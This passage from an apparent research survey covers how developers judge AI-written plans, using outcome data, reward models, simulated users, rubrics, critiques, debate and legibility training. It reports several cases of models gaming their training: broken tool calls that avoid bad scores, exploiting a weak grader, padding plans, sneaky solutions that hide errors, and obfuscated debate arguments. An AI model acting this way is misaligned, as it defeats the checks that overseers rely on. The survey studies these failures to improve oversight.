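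### Late outcomes and missing replies

Some developers already use what happens after a reply as a training signal. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer model on signals from real use. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both measures are taken after the user has seen the work, but neither proves that the code worked.

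In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) instead use the user's next message to train the model. They give the model this message and measure how it changes the probability of each word or part of a word in the model's original reply. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the parts whose probability rose and less likely to produce the others. For example, if a user asks for a yes or no and then complains about a longer answer, the method penalises the extra words.

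After training on 14,000 conversations, most of the models tested did somewhat better on standard tests of instruction following and general ability, but those tests do not measure whether users achieved more. Users also only sometimes report an outcome in their next message. "The code crashes when I run it" describes an outcome, but "make it friendlier" is a preference about the text.

Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of the about 20,000 conversations in the original collection because the user never wrote back. Some of those users may have got what they needed, and others may have given up. If users are more likely to stay silent after some results than others, the remaining replies can favour the wrong plan.

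In the next example, also invented, 100 people use each popcorn plan. Those who fail with plan A seldom notice, because 81.78 looks like a proper answer, while those who fail with plan B get visibly stuck and often complain.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who succeed | 60 | 80 |
| Successful users who reply | 6 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Unsuccessful users who reply | 4 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| Replies that report success | 60% | 44% |

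Plan A looks better, although it helps fewer people. To correct this, the developer can contact a random sample of silent users, check their results and estimate how often successful and unsuccessful users reply. Dividing each group's number of replies by its reply rate gives an estimate of the group's size. For plan B, 8 replies from successful users at a rate of 0.1 give 80 successes, and 10 replies from unsuccessful users at a rate of 0.5 give 20 failures.

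Models can also learn to exploit gaps in their training data. AI Beat (2026), a news site, reports that Cursor at first filtered malformed outputs out of Composer's training data. On hard tasks, the model learnt to produce broken tool calls (commands to other software), because a broken call could not receive a bad score. Developers should count an output that produces no result as a failure unless they know something else caused the missing result.

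Delay causes a similar bias. Suppose a developer scores plans for filing a tax return one week after people receive them. People who found the plan easy have mostly finished, while those who struggled are still working or have given up. Scoring only the finished returns makes a confusing plan look good. The developer should set a deadline in advance, long enough for most people to finish, and record anyone who misses it as unfinished.

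The model may have changed by the time the results arrive. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, according to AI Beat, so a result that took three weeks to arrive would be about a model the company had already replaced many times. Slow outcomes are more useful for checking whether faster signals can be trusted. A wait of weeks need not cause heavy drop-out. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 95% of participants returned after two to three weeks, and drop-out did not differ detectably between groups.

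### Choosing when to ask

If a reliable check exists and enough people can try the plan, the developer should measure the outcome. Without such a check, the best choice is a rating by people who have seen the result. Judgements made before the result is known should cover only what the judge can already observe.

| Judgement | What it can tell the developer | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote beforehand | Whether the plan has visible faults, such as a missing step | Trying the plan is too slow, costly or risky, or the developer is choosing which plans to test |
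| Rating after use | Whether the steps were clear, and where the user got stuck | The experience itself matters, or the developer wants to repair the plan |
| Rating after the outcome | Whether the result met the user's needs | Only the user can judge the result, and will learn it before the deadline |
| Measured outcome | Success, time taken and later unaided performance | A reliable check exists, and the developer can afford enough executions |

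For the popcorn plans, this means measuring accuracy and time. For a week of family meals, it means asking the family at the end of the week which meals they cooked and whether they would use the plan again.

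## Using models in place of users

When testing plans on people costs too much, developers can use models in place of users or annotators. A reward model scores a plan. A model judge, usually a general-purpose language model with written instructions, reads two plans and picks one. An agent or simulated user carries out a plan, and software records the result.

In the popcorn example, a reward model might score plan A higher just because it is shorter. A model judge might notice that plan A ends in a decimal, but only if it works through the numbers. An agent has to do the division and submit either 81.78 or 82, so its result is a real outcome, but a person might get a different one. An agent that always rounds succeeds with both plans, although 40% of people fail with plan A.

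### How stand-ins did in Planorama

Balepur and colleagues compared all three kinds of stand-in with the outcome labels from their human users. They had six reward models that do well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, score both plans in every pair. They also had GPT-4o judge each pair twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as a tie unless GPT-4o picked the same plan both times.

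The agent was also GPT-4o. It received one step at a time, as the users did, and for each step it reasoned about what to do, called a calculator or search tool, and read the result. The researchers combined its accuracy and time into a label in the same way as for the users.

| | Picks the plan that helped people, maths | Same, trivia | Picks the plan that helped the agent, maths | Same, trivia |
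|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six reward models | 51% to 60% | 51% to 53% | 39% to 43% | 35% to 43% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Users' majority vote | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |

Across both subjects, the agent matched 60% of the human labels, the judge 57.5% and the users' votes 53.8%. With 300 pairs, the agent and the judge both did better than chance, but their leads over the votes could each be due to luck. Errors in the labels also pull every figure in the first two columns toward 50%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that judges who are not doing the task may be less biased, which would explain the judge's small lead if it is real.

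GPT-4o was both the judge and the agent, yet the judge picked the plan that worked better for the agent in only 53.5% of pairs, hardly better than chance. Like people, the model had difficulty predicting from a plan's text how well the plan would work.

### Why reward models fell below chance

Each of the six reward models picked the plan that helped the agent in only 37% to 42% of the 300 pairs. Guessing would very rarely produce a figure that low. However, the models did not fail independently. They often agreed with each other on more than 80% of pairs, probably because they learnt from similar data.

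A result below 50% means the reward models favoured something that made plans worse for the agent. Balepur and colleagues suspect that reward models, trained on preference data from many domains, learn to favour features that have little to do with helpfulness. Their regression supports this for trivia. Each extra step raised a plan's lead among the models judging it (the reward models and the GPT-4o judge combined) by about 17 percentage points, but plans with fewer steps worked better for the agent. This may be partly because each extra step takes time for more reasoning and tool calls.

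The maths results are harder to explain. The models that read the plans preferred repetitive wording and words taken from the question, but none of the five measured features clearly predicted which maths plans helped the agent.

Surface features explained 37% of the variation in the models' preferences in maths and 58% in trivia, compared with 12% and 14% of the variation in users' votes. Part of this difference comes from combining several models' judgements, which reduces random variation. Even so, a developer who replaces voters with reward models may only swap one bias for another. In trivia, users preferred plans with fewer steps, while the models preferred plans with more.

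### What an agent's success can miss

The agent did best in trivia, perhaps because it ran each search itself and could land on a useless page, as some users did. However, its search tool returned only the first paragraph of a page and the five sentences closest to the query, whereas users could read the whole page.

The results also depend on which model carries out the plans. Planorama used questions that GPT-4o had failed without a plan, so a good plan had room to improve its answers. A newer model would probably solve nearly all of these questions with either plan. Only its speed would then differ between plans, and a developer couldn't use its accuracy to tell which plan is better for people. The developer could use a weaker model as the agent, or run the agent many times with some randomness and count the failures, but would need to check that the agent fails where people do.

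If a task has no answer key, a developer may want another model to judge the record of what the agent did, but this becomes unreliable for long tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested reward models and model judges on pairs of attempts by tool-using agents, each 2 to 64 turns long. Accuracy fell sharply on the longest attempts. A panel of other models had labelled which attempt in each pair was better. People checked 291 pairs and mostly agreed with each other about the better attempt, but nobody measured whether the attempts helped a user.

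### Predicting what users want

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can predict real users' opinions. Both concern tools that write research reports from scientific papers. The studies measured what users wanted or approved of, not whether the reports helped users do better research.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's interests from papers they choose, proposes ways to tailor a report to those interests, and writes the report. The tool did well on tests with synthetic users and model judges. The team then interviewed 21 people for 90 minutes each as they used it. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the tool overstated how widely a statement applied to someone's work,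 or proposed changes that made a report too narrow.

The researchers checked whether model judges could have predicted these complaints. For each output that a user disliked because of a particular fault, the test included two outputs that the same user liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four model judges were each given a definition of the fault and six examples, but they never did significantly better than that.

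The judges' assessments may still contain useful information. A judge that catches 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the liked ones is also right two-thirds of the time (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3), but its warnings would help in choosing which outputs a person should check. Developers should report a judge's accuracy on liked and disliked outputs separately, as well as its overall accuracy.

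In the DRACULA study, Balepur and colleagues had 19 computer science researchers use a similar tool for five weeks. Before each report, the tool proposed actions such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers chose the ones they wanted. Afterwards, they judged how well the tool had carried them out. This produced 8,103 choices and 5,230 judgements.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 different information about a user and had it predict which actions that person would choose. They scored its predictions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to chosen and rejected actions, so always guessing "chosen" gets a low score.

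| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.497 |
| The user's own written rules for an ideal tool | 0.603 |
| Past choices by all users | 0.614 |
| Rules that GPT-5 inferred from the user's choices | 0.631 |
| The user's own past choices | 0.683 |

A user's own past choices improved predictions most. With an equal number of examples drawn from all users, the score was only 0.600, so the gain came from using that user's choices rather than from the number of examples. Adding the papers a user had selected made predictions worse.

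Models may not be able to predict users' choices much better overall, because those choices change. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their earlier questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same cases. One person no longer wanted definitions because the report was now for their own use. But some users were very consistent, and GPT-5 predicted two of them much worse than they predicted themselves.

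A developer can use this result to offer people options they will like. In a follow-up, users chose 86% of a model's actions when it based them on the users' past choices, compared with 82% when it based them only on the question. However, predicting users' votes on plans more accurately does not solve the main problem, because Planorama users did about equally well with the plans they preferred and the plans they did not. A record of each user's past results might be more useful. In the popcorn example, a developer could use it to identify the less skilled users, who gain 35 percentage points from plan B. No study has yet tested this for plans.

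### Rewards from simulated conversations

A model standing in for the user can also supply a training reward by simulating what happens after a reply. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method did this for purchases, and *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did it for longer conversations in which a model and a user work together on documents, code or maths problems.

To score a reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. Each continuation receives

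task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

and the reply's reward is the average. Task success comes from comparing the final result with a reference solution or running tests on it. A model judge supplies the interactivity rating.

Simulating later turns can change which reply scores higher. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code but adds unrequested steps, such as removing common words. Reply B asks what the user needs. A model judge that rates only immediate helpfulness rates A higher. A check of task success gives both replies zero, because A's code is wrong and B contains no code. When the simulation runs for two or three more turns, B scores much higher, because the user's answers lead to correct code.

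In tests with a simulated user, the best version of the trained model solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 11% before training and 12.5% when the untrained model was told to ask more questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing, so part of the gain could come from adapting to that simulator.

The researchers therefore also had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants, assigned at random. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the untrained one and spent 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that a reward from simulated users can benefit real ones, at least by saving time. The evidence on quality is weaker, because the only ratings of the documents came from the people who wrote them.

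### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user who is too competent makes plans look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent in both cases.

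The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong, so the agent had fewer misunderstandings to sort out.

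Plans could benefit from the same effect. A simulated user that reads every word and never skips a step would succeed even with a plan that crams two calculations into one sentence.

Models that were more capable or trained specifically to imitate users were not always more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rates with the simulated user also moved further from its success rates with people. A developer who tells a simulated user to make mistakes should therefore check that they resemble the mistakes people make.

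Simulated customers also gave the service better ratings than people did. The benchmark's automatic check could not simply replace people's ratings either. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they could not see whether the agent had changed the database correctly. But the check also gave no credit for other valid solutions.

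*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulators made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the success rate would not correct the error. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

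*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results, based on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Simulators that received a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, simulators and people would put two randomly chosen items in the same order about three times in four. That is useful for comparing many assistants, but the agreement is with people's ratings, not with the results people achieved.

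### Testing a stand-in against human results

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding when a model may replace an annotator. It needs only a modest set of human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a small set of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the labels still agree about as well as before. About 100 items are often enough.

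These tests suit tasks where human judgement is the standard. They do not show that a stand-in can predict help, because a model that shares the voters' taste for short plans could pass. For help, a developer needs results from people:

1. Set aside questions that played no part in training the stand-in or writing its instructions.
2. Have people carry out one of the two plans for each question, assigned at random, and record their success and time.
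3. Have the stand-in choose a plan from each pair without seeing these results.
4. Compare the people who happened to receive the stand-in's choice with those who received the other plan.

A model that stands in for users can be tested in the same way that Planorama tested whether users choose well for themselves, with the model's choice in place of the user's. If the success rates of two plans typically differ by 10 percentage points and the model picks the better plan 65% of the time, people given the plans it chose will succeed 3 points more often than people given the plans it rejected. At a success rate of 85%, detecting this difference takes about 4,400 independent executions, roughly as many as Planorama collected in total.

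The developer should run the same test on the users' majority vote and on simple rules, such as always choosing the plan with fewer steps. On the Planorama trivia questions, shorter plans helped more, so a stand-in that had only learnt to count steps would look useful there. An expensive agent is worth running only if it beats the best of these rules. The developer should also split the results by skill and language background, since a stand-in may work for some groups but not others.

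A stand-in needs a new test whenever the model behind it changes. The test can reuse the existing human results, because people received their plans at random and the new version can choose from the same pairs. But if the developer keeps adjusting the stand-in until it does well on those pairs, the result will overstate how well it works. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate human data to improve a simulator and to test it. A new version of the model that writes the plans needs new human results, because its plans may fail in different ways. Zhou and colleagues suggest a small human sample that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks.

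### Sending uncertain pairs to people

Balepur and colleagues suggest collecting real outcomes for selected cases only. One way to select them is to compare two stand-ins and send people the pairs on which they disagree. The published Planorama figures show how well this would have worked. The share of pairs in which two sources both match the label is

(first source's match + second source's match − share of disagreements) / 2

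The GPT-4o judge and agent both matched the label on (57.5 + 60 − 46.5) / 2, or 35.5%, of all pairs. They agreed on 53.5% of pairs, so when they agreed, they matched the label 66% of the time. The figures below are approximate because of ties.

| Two sources | Pairs on which they agree | Match with the label when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge and GPT-4o agent | 54% | 66% |
| Users' vote and GPT-4o agent | 52% | 63% |
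| Users' vote and GPT-4o judge | 68% | 58% |
| Two reward models (QRM and Skywork) | 91% | 53% |

Agreement between sources is most informative when they work differently. The judge reads the plan and the agent carries it out, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. The two reward models agree on almost everything, and the second adds nothing to the first. When the judge and the agent disagreed, the agent matched the label only 53% of the time, so human results would add most on those pairs.

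For 10,000 pairs like these, the judge and agent would disagree on about 4,650. Having people try the plans in those pairs would cost about $70,000, at 15 executions per pair and a dollar per execution. A developer who cannot afford this could leave most of those pairs out of the training data, but the remaining data would then contain fewer of the subtle differences that a reward model also has to learn.

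People should also try the plans in a random sample of the pairs on which the judge and the agent agree. If both models round numbers automatically, they may agree that popcorn plan A is fine even though it doesn't say to round, and only a human user will submit the unrounded 81.78.

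## Judging plans that cannot be tried out cheaply

A user can try a popcorn plan in a minute or two and check the result against an answer key. People also ask models for research designs, treatment plans, policy proposals and plans for rewriting large programs. Those take much longer to try, so the judge has to decide mainly from the text, and a wrong decision can waste months of work.

### Three reasons why judging is hard

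Some plans have no agreed standard of success. For example, one council member may want a housing policy to lower rents while another wants it to protect existing tenants, and no trial can settle which aim matters more. The people the plan will affect need to agree on criteria before anyone judges it.

Other plans have a clear standard for success, but their results come late. A plan to prevent heart attacks works if fewer patients have one over the next ten years. The developer needs earlier evidence, for example from a trial of the riskiest step or from old plans whose results are already known.

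A judge may also lack the expertise to see what is wrong with a plan. A manager reading a plan for moving a customer database may not notice that it will lose records, although an engineer would. Such a judge needs help from an expert or an aid such as a written list of possible faults.

Fixing one of these problems does little for the others. An expert can't make a ten-year result arrive sooner, and the council can't use a quick trial to decide whose interests come first. Research plans often have all three problems.

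### What happened when researchers carried out the plans

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well experts' ratings of research ideas hold up once somebody does the research. They took the ideas from their earlier study, in which experts rated proposals by human researchers and by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. The model wrote 24 of the ideas and people wrote 19. Researchers named the topics they preferred and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

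| Average score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work, but lower on every measure after it. With so few projects, the final gaps could be due to luck. The evidence that the model's scores fell further is much stronger. Its ideas dropped 1.88 points on effectiveness, compared with 0.05 for human ideas (p = 0.003).

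The model's ideas lost three times as much in overall score as the human ideas. Reviewers may hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a proposal, but that would lower the scores of both groups. Careless execution doesn't explain the difference either, since reviewers found the projects in both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas. People working on human ideas did spend more time (113 hours against 94), which may have helped those projects a little.

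The written reviews suggest why the scores fell. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and rated how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

Some proposals also included steps that were impractical or impossible. One of the model's ideas won praise for planning to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate the outputs, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, to save time and money. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six does not change the main result. Another of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that does not exist. A judge could catch both kinds of problem early by checking that the materials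 exist and that the team has the time and money for each step.

The early ratings also did little to separate better ideas from worse ones within the model's ideas or within the human ones. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. Both figures are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings may have been useless or moderately informative.

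All the ideas were about prompting language models, a topic Si and colleagues chose because people could test such ideas within three months. The results may not carry over to other fields or newer models. The final scores are also opinions, though the reviewers gave them after seeing the outcome.

Each project cost about $2,660 in pay, not counting computing and reviews. Telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one would take about 90 projects per group, or roughly $480,000 in pay. A developer can't do this for routine training, but can have people carry out a small random sample of plans to find out which kinds the judges overrate.

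### Rubrics drawn from finished research

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks one at a time. It suits plans without an agreed standard, because people can argue about the criteria before they see any plan. But writing a new rubric for every task takes expert time.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had models extract rubrics from published papers and used them to train writers of research plans:

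1. A model reads a paper and describes the goal that the researchers started with, including any constraints.
2. It drafts 15 criteria for a good plan, using the whole paper, and a second model keeps the best 10.
3. The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan.
4. A copy of that model from before training, which can see the rubric, grades the plan. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general rules, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

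The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan runs over 750 words. A plan that meets 7 of 10 criteria scores 0.7, and the same plan at 800 words scores −0.3. Without a limit, the model learnt to write much longer plans, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion. The method works without a stronger grader because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one.

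Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. For each of 100 goals, three experts each spent up to 45 minutes on the comparison.

| Question | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall to a graduate student | 70% |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77% |
| More thorough investigation | 73% |
| Would lead to better results if followed exactly | 73% |
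| Clearer what to do | 44% |
| More feasible | 36% |

The experts expected better results from the trained model's plans but found them harder to carry out. The last two rows could matter more than the others to a person who has to follow the plan, because most failures in the Planorama study came from carrying out correct steps badly.

Nobody did the research, so even the judges' answers to the question about results are predictions. The 70% is a preference vote by careful, well-qualified judges. Si and colleagues' reviewers were experts too, and their predictions favoured the ideas whose scores later fell the most. A developer could test the rubric by randomly assigning researchers to carry out plans the model wrote before or after training.

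Experts judged 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan, but a criterion taken from one paper can also favour that paper's solution. One sample goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Its rubric required trial and error, which the goal never mentioned, so a sound plan that used another method would have lost a point.

A high score may also depend more on how fully a plan is written up than on whether it works. In one test, summaries of each paper's own method met only 24% of the criteria, while plans by a small trained model met 30%. Goel and colleagues blame vague summaries that left out important details. Yet the summarized methods had already led to published papers, while the small model's plans had not yet led to anything.

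A model can also learn to exploit its grader during training. The scores from the old copy kept rising, but after about 120 training steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer showed the same improvement. Later plans contained superfluous details, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

Experts can apply a rubric fairly consistently when it covers serious defects in finished work. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists graded 280 pieces of AI-assisted research for feasibility, consistency and whether the design could support its causal claims. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When three models judged which plan was better, the kappa between their majority verdict and the judgement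 of Goel and colleagues' experts was only 0.30. Neither figure shows that the criteria are the right ones.

### Written critiques

A critique lists specific problems in a plan. It helps judges who lack expertise or time, because confirming a problem is usually easier than finding it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of models trained to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, and 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. But the models seemed to recognise some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them, so a critique that lists no faults is weak evidence that a plan has none.

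McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code. It caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Reviewers who edited the model's critiques were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer false problems.

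When most plans are sound, a critic can catch most of the faulty ones and still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans have a serious fault, and that a critic flags 80% of the faulty plans and 25% of the sound ones. It flags 16 faulty plans and 20 sound ones, so a judge who accepts every critique will reject more sound plans than faulty ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When people checked the answers in which the critic reported a problem, they found a serious fault in 24% of them. Second reviewers without critiques found similarly serious faults in only 6% of flawless-rated answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers in the first group, and its comments may have made the reviewers harsher.

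Critiques can also pull judges towards the same view. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique helped, or just that everyone had read about the same issues. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research showing that model-written reviews tend to focus on technical validity and neglect novelty. Judges can protect their own view by writing down a verdict before they read the critique.

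Whether a critique helps also depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. The judge saw the answer with either a defence of it or arguments from both its author and a critic.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. For these three pairs, judges approved fewer wrong answers (by 7 to 10 points) and rejected right ones about as often as before. During training, approving a flawed answer teaches the model to write more answers like it.

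In the other two pairs, the critic made no detectable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges checked less themselves after seeing a critique. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks its claims. They warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that nobody knows whether this conclusion holds for work that no program can check.

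A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This makes critiques cheaper than a full debate.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks a winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should hear about problems that a single adviser would leave out. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. A person who asks a chatbot for a plan and then questions it is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

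*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with consultancy, where a single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than with debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with advisers that were stronger models, and became less accurate as a result.

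*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser for people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more correct verdicts and fewer changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who started with mainstream views and were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20% with a single adviser and by 10% with a debate.

A larger study gives weaker support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people two-choice questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the judges began with a wrong belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

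The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges may have ended up no more accurate than chance. The difference between the two groups' final results could also be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to have corrected some wrong beliefs without making the judges reliable.

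Carro and colleagues' results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which was not quite statistically significant. In panels of similar model judges, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Developers who use a panel should therefore record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

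These debates were about factual questions with right answers. In a debate about plans, both models may argue honestly, one for the cheaper plan and the other for the safer one. The judge may learn more about both plans but still has to decide how much the extra safety is worth.

### Splitting a plan into claims that people can check

People can check the claims a long plan depends on instead of judging the plan as a whole. A plan for moving a database might assume that the new system accepts every type of record, that the copy takes less than a weekend, and that staff can restore the old version. A different expert can check each claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes iterated amplification, a similar idea for training in which answers to easier questions combine into a training signal for a harder one.

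A plan can be bad even if every claim in it is true. Every step of popcorn plan A is correct, but the plan has no instruction to round. So the judge also has to check what the plan leaves out.

Small doubts also accumulate. If a plan depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each is 90% likely, the chance falls to about 35%. A judge would find it hard to tell 95% from 90% for any one claim, yet the difference could decide whether the plan is worth trying.

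A model can even make an easy question harder by splitting it into many hard claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem when one debater does it and the other can't find the false claim, even if it knows that one exists. For example, if one of 20 claims is false and an expert can check only five at random, the expert will miss it three times out of four.

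In the proposed solution, one model supplies the claims and the other estimates how probable each one is. The mathematical guarantee does not cover arguments that fail when these probabilities change slightly, which may include a plan that depends on ten uncertain claims. Where possible, a developer should ask for plans with fewer critical assumptions, or with a fallback for each assumption.

The benefit of structure may depend on the judge's ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models settle their disagreements step by step and the judge checks the agreed result. Compared with debate, the weakest model judges did 6.3% better on average, while two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The stronger judges probably benefited from seeing the models argue. Two models can also agree on the same mistake, in which case the judge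 sees no objection to it.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a solution-writing model to produce work that is easier to check. The other aids do not change the text of the plan.

They first showed why this might be necessary. When they trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers, it became more accurate, but its working became hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate. Even if such a model wrote a good plan, a judge would have trouble telling that it was good.

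Their alternative repeats two steps. First, a small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then a larger model learns to write solutions in two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, which makes it harder to fool.

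Over several rounds, people also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training, and more often correct. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

The same training produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. Its errors became subtler, and people seemed to catch fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was far too small, and it didn't make solutions easier to check when the verifier was as large as the writer.

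The method also needs problems with known answers, which research and policy plans lack. A developer could train on plans that people can test easily and hope that the clearer writing carries over to other plans, but Kirchner and colleagues tested only school maths. Such training is also meant to produce clear reasoning, not true conclusions, as Elasky and colleagues point out, and a plan that is easy to check can still be hard to follow.

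### Testing an aid where the truth is known

Before relying on an aid, a developer should test it on plans whose results are known. Elasky and colleagues trace one such design, called sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by Cotra and to question-answering experiments by Bowman and colleagues in 2022. Non-experts do a task with help from a model, and the researchers see how close they come to experts. A developer could test an aid for judging plans as follows:

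1. Collect pairs of plans with reliable results that the judges haven't seen.
2. Randomly assign non-experts to judge the pairs with or without the aid.
3. Have experts judge the same pairs without the aid.
4. Score everyone against the results, and calculate

share of the gap closed = (aided − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

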